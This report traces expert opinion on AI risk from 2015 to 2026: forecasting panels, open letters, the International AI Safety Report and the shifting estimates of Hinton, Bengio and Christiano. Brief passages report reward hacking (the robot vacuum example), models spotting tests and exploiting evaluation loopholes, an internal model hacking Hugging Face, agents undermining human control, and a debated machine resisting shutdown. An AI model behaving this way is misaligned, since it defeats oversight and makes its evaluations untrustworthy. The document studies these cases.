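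Only ten of the 89 people in the audience called themselves experts, so the study is poor evidence about how specialists revise their views over several years.

### A panel that can follow experts for years

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to continue it until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 who work in industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take the surveys. Each monthly survey, or wave, has its own theme, so most questions have so far appeared only once. The panel had reached its tenth wave by the time of the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

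A question from the first wave caused a dispute over what the panel's answers mean. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Members predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, and Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of a world closest to that scenario.

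Panel members are asked to predict each other's answers because nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly. The institute can instead poll the panel in 2030 and reward the members who predicted the result well.

Critics objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, one panel member might be sure that progress by 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of colleagues will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both could answer 23%, but only the second sees a 23% chance of clearly rapid progress.

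One of the paper's authors at first defended reading the answers as probabilities. This has some basis, because if members report the share of the panel they expect on average to say "rapid", that share equals the chance that a randomly chosen colleague will say it. But members may not have answered that way, and even if they did, the figure is the chance that a colleague chooses the rapid scenario, not the chance that the scenario happens. By early December 2025, the institute had reworded the result as a prediction that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario.

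The critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One critic considered this close to AGI, but some respondents thought AI had already reached this level. If the institute repeats the question and support for "rapid" increases, members may expect more progress, or they may expect their colleagues to apply a lower standard when judging it.

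A later question about AGI avoids part of this problem because its answer is a probability. In the eighth wave, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer among experts was 80%, though this still depends on other members' opinions.

Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post on the fifth wave made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did.

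### The first repeated question

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question. Members had to place AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking of inventions by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("of the century") and agriculture is at level 9 ("of the millennium"). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers with those from nine months earlier:

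| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The comparison for experts and superforecasters covers only the 264 who answered both times, so new members can't explain the increase. But about a third of the original 400 or so are missing from it, and their forecasts may have changed differently. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the forecasts of economists, computer scientists and the other professions, so it probably doesn't matter much if one profession dropped out more than another.

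The average rose only slightly, but 15% of the 264 people went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Some of this is probably noise, since people asked the same difficult question twice rarely give exactly the same answer. But noise should move answers up about as often as down, so it is less likely to explain the rise in the average.

Nine months of AI progress halved the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI's importance, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, whereas four months of organised argument in 2022 had barely affected a disagreement about extinction. This fits with the concerned forecasters of 2023, who changed their views mainly because of the news. The two questions are very different, though, because people can agree that AI will matter as much as electricity without agreeing that it is dangerous.

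The panel has no comparable trend for risk yet. It first covered catastrophic risk in detail in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. Members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and did so separately for a world of slow AI progress by 2030 and a world of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for experts:

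| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

When the question set no condition on progress, the experts' estimates were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

Comparing these figures with the 12% from the 2022 tournament doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two panels had different mixes of experts and no one has shown that any individual's estimate fell. The tournament's experts included researchers who specialise in existential risk, while a fifth of the newer panel are economists.

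If the institute asks again, the split between slow and rapid progress will help show why members' estimates changed. If a member with the median views for 2100 becomes ten percentage points more confident in rapid progress and ten points less confident in slow progress, their overall estimate should rise by only 0.8 points (10% of the difference between 10% and 2%), and both figures in the bottom row should stay the same. If their 10% estimate for rapid progress rises, they have concluded that rapid progress is more dangerous than they thought.

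## Joint statements and expert reports from 2015 to 2026

Organisers of joint statements write a position first and then look for people who agree with it, whereas survey teams ask a question and collect the answers. Seven joint statements about AI have drawn wide attention since 2015. The main danger named in them changed several times, but so did what the organisers asked for and whom they invited to sign.

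### The seven statements

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, organised five of them. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy, wrote the 2023 sentence on extinction. Two other non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

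| Statement | Sponsor | Signatories | Risks named, in order | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter, January 2015 | FLI | 11,251, including many leading AI researchers | None in the letter. In the attached paper: job loss and inequality, legal and ethical problems (including weapons), unreliable systems, long-term loss of control | More research on making AI robust and beneficial |
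| Autonomous weapons letter, July 2015 | FLI | 34,378, mostly from outside AI and robotics | Arms race, weapons reaching terrorists and dictators, public backlash against AI | Ban offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | FLI | 5,720 AI researchers and others | Many, including unsafe systems, lost privacy, an arms race, existential risk and self-improving AI | Follow 23 principles |
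| Pause letter, March 2023 | FLI | 31,810 researchers, technology leaders and others | Propaganda, job loss, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Over 350 at launch: AI scientists, company heads and other public figures | Extinction | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
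| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | FLI | Over 700 at launch and 134,015 later: scientists, politicians, religious leaders, celebrities and the public | Economic obsolescence, lost freedom and control, threats to national security, extinction | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies | Automated AI research that outruns human understanding and control | US support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development |

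The totals are a poor guide to expert support because most of FLI's statements are open to the public. When the weapons letter had 20,171 signatures, only 2,981 (15%) came from AI and robotics researchers, according to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against autonomous weapons. AFP counted more than 700 signatures on the superintelligence statement on its first day, and FLI's website later listed 134,015. An earlier count of 71,390 included 5,000 signatures from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

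### From weapons to automated AI research

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mentions only "potential pitfalls". An attached paper, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published under the same title, gives the details. It begins with short-term problems, first unemployment and inequality, then law and ethics (liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy), and then robustness, which means getting AI systems to behave as intended. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt if it can empty its own container.

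Russell and colleagues discussed long-term problems second. They argued that research was justified even if the chance of AI surpassing people at most mental tasks was "merely non-negligible", just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Their last topic was superintelligence and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. They quoted a 2008–09 expert panel that reported "overall skepticism" about this but still wanted more research.

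Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) dealt only with weapons. Its signatories warned that autonomous weapons were feasible within "years, not decades". Because such weapons need no rare materials, the signatories expected that every major military would mass-produce them and that some weapons would reach the black market.

At least eight of the 14 notable signatories that Stop Killer Robots lists had also signed the January letter, among them Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis and Stephen Hawking. They signed two very different lists of dangers within months because the letters had different audiences, not because they had changed their minds. The January letter was for people who fund and do research, and the later one was for governments that could agree to a ban.

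The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are even less of a ranking. The list runs from research policy through ethics to "longer-term issues", so a low position only means that the drafters thought a problem was further off. The arms race is number 18, catastrophic and existential risks are number 21, and self-improving AI is number 22. Principle 21 calls for efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", which someone who thinks the risks' expected impact is tiny could accept.

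In 2023, extinction became the most prominent risk in joint statements. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens with questions about propaganda, automated jobs, nonhuman minds that might "replace us", and loss of control of civilisation. Ten weeks later, signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* agreed in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At least ten of them had signed the 2015 research letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Hassabis and Russell. The 2015 paper had already discussed superintelligent machines that people might fail to control, so the subject wasn't new to these signatories, but they were newly willing to sign a text solely about extinction.

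The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security risks and, last, "even potential human extinction". The dangers seem to be ordered from least to most extreme, so extinction's place at the end does not mean it had become a lower priority.

By July 2026 the leading danger was automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) states that leading companies believe they could be close to automating this work, and that capabilities might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This is a version of the intelligence explosion that Russell and colleagues put at the end of their agenda. Loss of control is also an old fear, but the 2026 signatories describe a specific route to it and think it could begin soon.

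Several of them gave reasons in personal comments below the statement. Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that progress had surprised her every few months, no matter how often she revised her predictions.

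These comments are better evidence of changing views than the order of risks in any of the seven texts, because signatories cite things they saw and say these changed their expectations. But only 76 of the 1,171 signatories had left a comment, and they may have been the most alarmed.

### What a signature can and cannot show

A signature shows that someone was willing to be publicly associated with a text, which is enough to refute the claim that no serious researcher worries about extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety had roughly this aim for its one-sentence statement, since the preamble mentions creating "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*.

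A short text also leaves out whatever would divide its signatories. The signatories of the 2015 research letter included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, and Yann LeCun, who dismisses that fear. Both could agree that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". At least one of them would not have signed if the letter had included a sentence on the chance of extinction.

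None of the seven statements gives a probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign the 2023 sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 93% of an 89-person Harvard audience agreed with the sentence before the talk, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or more. At least 36% therefore agreed with it while putting the risk below 40%. In other surveys, 70% of US voters agreed with the sentence in July 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

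The sentence doesn't rank AI against the other two dangers either. A signatory could accept "alongside" and still think nuclear war is ten times as likely. Yet the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than the one people signed.

Similarly, in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the 2025 press release launching the superintelligence statement, FLI's president Max Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it", while Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both had endorsed the same two conditions. For a forecaster who wants to know what signatories believe, the statement itself is therefore a better starting point than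 the publicity around it.

It is harder to tell what people who don't sign think, because they may disagree, dislike one phrase, fear their employer's reaction or never have heard of the statement. Even if all of the first 350 or so signatories of the extinction statement had been among the 18,459 researchers ESPAI reached in 2023, they would have made up only about 2% of them. The Center for AI Safety presumably never asked most of the other 98% to sign, so their missing signatures don't show that they disagreed. ESPAI also has a low response rate, but AI Impacts knows how many people it invited and records the answers of respondents who aren't worried.

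The Center for AI Safety noted in 2023 that Meta's leaders had not signed its one-sentence statement on AI risk. Most people who decline to sign such statements never publish an explanation, but occasionally a non-signer does. In July 2026 Anthropic did not sign a letter supporting open-weight models (AI models that anyone can download). Three days later, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the company published its own position, which stressed cyberattacks, biological attacks and powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian governments.

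How organisers recruit signatories also matters. Only two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the early signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Nine months later, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Alarm may have spread within the companies, but the statements also differed in what they asked for and whom they were meant for. The 2025 statement called for prohibiting what many of these employees are trying to build, and its organisers were looking for public figures of all kinds. The 2026 statement was specifically for company employees. It asks only for tools that would make slowing down possible and, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, does not call for a stop or a pause.

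A request this mild can win support from AI companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's response that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Employees risk less by signing when their employer broadly agrees with them.

Even so, nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatories withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Anonymous signatories gained no publicity by signing, so they are less likely to have been posturing. But readers can't tell whether an anonymous signatory runs a research team or works in sales.

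The pause letter at first included false signatures in the names of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, PC Gamer reported in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI then began to verify new signatories. The Center for AI Safety confirmed the signatories of its own statement by email or personal contact.

### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter. These were the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. The students received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

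Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some didn't think a pause was the right step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

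These signatories mainly wanted to get a particular audience's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act and said that they, rather than a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted to reach the public. Baeza-Yates saw that the prominent names already on the letter could give it public impact.

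Signatories openly accepted a text that misdescribed their views because they liked its probable effect, and few seem to have thought this strategic framing dishonest. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that people obviously don't agree with everything in such a document and have to weigh it up.

When asked about their own concerns, the signatories mentioned misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, fraud, weapons, job loss and the concentration of power. A few put existential risk first. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Nearly all of the signatories believed that companies were too quickly deploying systems they didn't understand.

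Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), is a good example of how little a signature reveals about how a person ranks risks. In April 2023 he raised concerns with Struckman and Kupiec about propaganda, unreliable chatbots, poor engineering practice and systems that pursue a badly specified goal. About a month later, he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. He may have held all of these concerns at once, and readers could not tell from his two signatures how he ranked them.

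The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge its bias. FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers before publication, so these early signatories may differ from the tens of thousands who found the letter online. People with unusual reasons for signing might also be more eager to explain themselves. Still, the interviews are strong evidence against assuming that everyone who signed shared the letter's main fear.

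### The reply from critics

FLI supported the first sentence of its letter, on the "profound risks" of AI, by citing research that included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. This 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell is about the harms of large language models, such as biased output and the environmental impact of training. All four objected to how the letter used their work.

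The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published in reply on 31 March 2023, said that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems. It said regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. It agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling AI-generated media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters, and that ignoring current harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

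The critics are right that the letter omits some present harms, such as bias and the treatment of workers who label data. But its opening questions start with propaganda and job loss, and FLI also called for liability for harm caused by AI. Many of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were more worried about present problems than about extinction, and had signed partly because they hoped the publicity would help with those problems too.

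There is little sign that the March 2023 letter drew AI researchers' attention away from present harms. Seven months later, ESPAI respondents still put false information at the top of their concerns, and more of them were extremely concerned about bias than about a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Journalists and legislators may have reacted differently, but testing this would require comparing how much coverage and parliamentary time each danger received before and after the letter. Total attention to AI also grew that year, so present harms could have received more attention even if their share of it fell.

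Their argument about responsibility doesn't depend on any of this. If people picture the danger as a powerful digital mind, they may pay less attention to the company that built it and decided to sell it. *Pacing the Frontier* partly avoids this objection because it describes competition between companies and countries as the reason nobody slows down. But it asks governments to prepare for future systems and doesn't mention harm that existing products have already done.

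### The International AI Safety Report

After the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. The first full edition came out in January 2025 with 96 contributing experts, and the second in February 2026 with more than 100. About thirty countries nominated members of the advisory panel. The report summarises research for policymakers and does not recommend particular policies.

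The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes three expert views on loss of control: some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest probability but deserves attention because it would be so severe. A joint statement could not include all three views, because its signatories endorse a shared position. Contributors to the report advise on the text and need not endorse every sentence, so the number of contributors doesn't show how many experts agree with its conclusions.

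Neither edition ranks risks by importance. Both sort them into three groups by how the harm comes about:

| Group | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
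| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems, bias, loss of control | Unreliable systems, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market, global divide in AI research, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Labour market, human autonomy |

Bias and five systemic risks no longer have their own sections. Their removal is weak evidence about whether experts think these problems have shrunk, because the second edition was written to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Environmental harm, for example, can grow and still fall outside that scope. The critics of the pause letter could still reasonably object that governments will read less about bias as a result.

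The changes in the remaining sections are based more on evidence. On biological weapons, the first edition reported that one company had raised its own risk assessment from low to medium. By the second edition, several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would substantially help a novice make such a weapon. Concern did increase, although failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than demonstrating it.

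The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. The 2025 report described AI systems that could do cybersecurity tasks of low or medium difficulty. The 2026 report described a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software, and said that criminals and state-linked attackers were actively using AI. It still left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

The new section on human autonomy covers people who rely on AI for decisions or company. AI companion apps had gained tens of millions of users, a small share of whom showed signs of greater loneliness. The report found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

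The overall judgment on loss of control hardly changed between the two editions. Both describe existing systems as lacking the abilities needed to cause it. But the second adds that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes reassuring test results less trustworthy. New evidence has also emerged since February 2026. Mowshowitz noted that by the time *Pacing the Frontier* appeared that July, an internal OpenAI model had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

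## Individual researchers whose views changed or stayed the same

Reports and joint statements combine many people's views, so a change in them rarely shows whose mind changed. Dated statements by one researcher show whether that person's views changed. They also show where the person worked at the time, which helps when judging their incentives.

Reporters prefer to write about researchers who change their minds, such as a pioneer who turns against his own invention, so the six researchers below include three whose views hardly changed. All six are famous, and none is a typical AI researcher.

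| Researcher | Earlier position | Later position | Main employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2015: superintelligence no sooner than 2070 | 2026: a 10% chance of extinction is reasonable, perhaps within ten years | Google until 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2016: fear of dangerous machines misreads the state of the field | 2023: about a 20% chance of catastrophe | University of Montreal |
| Paul Christiano | 2023: 22% chance of an AI takeover | 2026: 15% chance of irreversible loss of control within three years | Alignment Research Center |
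| Stuart Russell | 2014: capable machines may pursue badly specified goals | 2025: the same | University of California, Berkeley |
| Yann LeCun | 2019: machines have no drive to dominate | 2026: language models are a dead end for superintelligence | Facebook (now Meta) until the end of 2025, then his own start-up |
| Andrew Ng | 2015: like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | 2023: companies exaggerate extinction to win favourable rules | Baidu until 2017, then his own companies |

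### Hinton's change of date

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. In 2015, when Hinton was working part-time at Google, he told *The New Yorker* that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. He also said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He already accepted, then, that AI more intelligent than people would be hard to control, which many of his colleagues reject, but he thought the problem was at least half a century away.

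In March 2023, while still at Google, Geoffrey Hinton told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. He announced his departure from Google in *The New York Times* on 1 May. Ranked by order of mention, his concerns in that article began with a flood of false photos, videos and text, followed by job loss and, later, the threat to humanity.

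Hinton gave his reasons in *MIT Technology Review* the next day. He had long assumed that making neural networks more like the brain would make them better, but he came to suspect that they already had a better way of learning than the brain. Thousands of copies of one model can train on different data and pool the resulting changes to their internal connections, so each copy gains what any of them learned, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. He was also impressed by GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, and by a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny.

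These events are good evidence about how soon machines might outthink people, but much weaker evidence about whether such machines would harm anyone. Hinton didn't need new evidence about harm, because he had already doubted in 2015 that people could control such machines. He seems to have genuinely changed his mind, mostly about when they might arrive.

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google is weaker evidence of conviction than the headlines suggested. He was 75 and gave age as one of his reasons, and he also said he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He gave up a job he was nearly finished with and gained a much larger audience. His earlier CBS interview is better evidence because he voiced the same worry while he still worked at Google.

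Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction has changed less than his estimate of when the danger will arrive. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that the chance was 10 to 20% within 30 years, and a little-known site, Puresource News, reported the same figure from a New York conference in mid-2026. On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, he said that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody really knows how to work it out, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report *AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or less.

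The programme had asked Hinton about a warning by Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) traces the figure they discussed, a chance of over 10% within a decade, to Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Both the number and the timeframe therefore came from the question, and Hinton mainly agreed with them.

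If Hinton meant the ten-year deadline seriously, his estimate of the near-term risk has risen, even though "10%" sounds like no change. His earlier estimate of 10 to 20% over 30 years, if spread evenly, amounts to about 3 to 7% in the first ten. An even spread is a crude assumption, because the risk should be low until very capable systems exist. 凤凰网 notes that Hinton did not explain why he had shortened the window. The systems of 2026 are an obvious possible reason, but unlike in 2023, he named no particular event.

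### Independent and adjusted estimates

In 2024 Hinton said that his own estimate of the existential risk was above 50%, but that he gave 10 to 20% in public to take into account the opinions of people he knew who thought it was lower.

An independent estimate is what a person concludes from the evidence and arguments alone. An adjusted estimate also treats other people's conclusions as evidence. A simple version is a weighted average:

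adjusted estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average of other people's estimates

Here w is the weight the person gives their own judgment. If Hinton's own figure was 50% and the people he had in mind averaged 5%, then a public figure of 15% means that w was about 0.22.

Adjusting an estimate toward those of peers is not dishonest, and it is often wise. If several equally well-informed people reach much lower numbers from the same evidence, one of the likelier explanations is that the outlier made a mistake. Someone who has to act on a single number should probably use the adjusted one.

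Averaging experts' published estimates counts some opinions twice if one expert has already adjusted his estimate toward the others'. Suppose Hinton's independent estimate is 50% and four colleagues each say 5%, which gives an average of 14%. If Hinton has already moved to 14% out of respect for his colleagues' views, a journalist who averages the five published figures will get 6.8%.

If all five experts adjust fully, each gives 14%. The average is then right, but readers would see five experts who agree, although one is very alarmed and four are not.

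Adjusted estimates can also change without new evidence about AI. If the four colleagues raised their estimates to 15%, Hinton's adjusted figure would go from 14% to 22% even though his own reading of the evidence hadn't changed. Several prominent researchers who adjust for one another's views could raise their estimates in turn this way, and each increase would look like independent confirmation of the one before.

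Hinton didn't say on *Newsnight* whether his 10% was an independent or an adjusted estimate. It was almost certainly adjusted, because otherwise his independent estimate would have dropped by a factor of five since 2024, which is hard to reconcile with everything else he said that evening.

### Bengio's account of his own resistance

Bengio signed the 2015 research letter. In an *MIT Technology Review* interview a year later, he dismissed the idea that researchers were on course to invent dangerously intelligent machines. He thought people who believed this misunderstood how primitive the systems were. The two positions are compatible because the letter committed him to very little on this point.

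Bengio moved from dismissal to alarm gradually. In October 2019, when LeCun and Russell argued on Facebook about whether a machine would resist being switched off so that it could complete its task, Bengio pressed LeCun to answer Russell's point.

In March 2023 he signed the pause letter. A few days later he explained on his website that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, and that he had changed his mind because progress had accelerated unexpectedly. He described systems that could pass for human in conversation. He thought political manipulation through disinformation was the easiest risk to foresee, and he also warned that someone might build autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human values. That July he told the US Senate that he and others had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought it could take years or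 a couple of decades. The same month he told Australia's ABC that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 prompted Bengio's change of view, which, like Hinton's, was more about when a powerful system might arrive than about whether it would be dangerous. Bengio already knew the arguments about danger, partly from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In August 2023 he explained in writing why he had resisted them. He wrote that it is painful for researchers to accept that their life's work might do great harm, and that people who see themselves as doing good look for reasons to reject the idea. Loyalty to colleagues adds to this resistance.

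This admission makes his earlier dismissal weaker evidence, because by his own account he hadn't found a flaw in the concern. If he had, his change of mind would raise the question of why he no longer saw it as a flaw. Other researchers who built these systems presumably feel the same pressure, so their reassurances may deserve slightly less weight too.

The same reasoning applies to people whose work now depends on concern about AI risk. When Bengio changed his view in 2023, he lost some peace of mind and the approval of some colleagues. The change later led to his chairing the *International AI Safety Report* and, in June 2025, to about $30 million from donors to start LawZero, a non-profit that designs safer AI. By then, abandoning the concern would have gone against his interests. In January 2026 he said he had become much more optimistic, but he credited LawZero's own research, so this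 shift didn't go against his interests.

### What moved in Christiano's numbers

Chivers (2026) recalls in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano wrote an influential AI safety paper in 2016 with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later worked for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Unlike Hinton and Bengio, he had worried about loss of control for his whole career in the field.

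In April 2023 he told a podcast that there was perhaps "a 10 to 20% chance of A.I. takeover" with most humans dead, and up to a 50-50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level, Fortune (2023) reported. Some listeners confused the two numbers, so he published a list of separate estimates. It can be set beside what he said in 2026:

| Date | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | None | 22% |
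| April 2023 | Most humans die | Ten years after powerful AI | 20% |
| April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years after powerful AI | 46% |
| 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| 9 September 2026 | The same | Three years | 15% |
| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

The 46% includes wars, terrorism and other ways that people could ruin their own future in a period of rapid change, so it is not comparable with the 15% from 2026. Christiano became more worried between the two estimates, although comparing them directly would suggest that he became much less worried.

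The 22% estimate is the most comparable to the 2026 figures. It had no deadline, though he thought almost all of the takeover risk would fall within ten years of powerful AI arriving. If his overall estimate is still 22%, about two-thirds of that risk now falls in the next three years. He expects the danger much sooner than he did before, but doesn't necessarily think it is larger.

In November, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A third of 22% is about 7%, which lies between his September and November figures for one year. His figures are therefore roughly what he would have given if he had only come to expect superintelligence sooner, without changing his estimate of how dangerous it is.

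Another pair of estimates also suggests that Christiano's views have changed little. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his current view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. The match is partly luck, because the conditions differ and Christiano said in 2023 that his numbers could vary between 33% and 66% from day to day. But Mowshowitz also thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016.

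*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) suggests that the board member's one-year estimate rose from 4% to 10% in ten weeks, but his own wording, "more like" 10%, was looser than the title's "about 10%". His September figure of 4% was already "more like" 10% than 1% in terms of ratios, since 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He may well have become more worried over those weeks, but this phrase can't establish that.

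His reasons are unusually specific. In September, Christiano (2026) cited OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He argued that this could set off an intelligence explosion, with more algorithmic progress in six months than in the past decade. He also cited recent incidents as public evidence that agents trained to maximise reward may undermine human control. In November, he also pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

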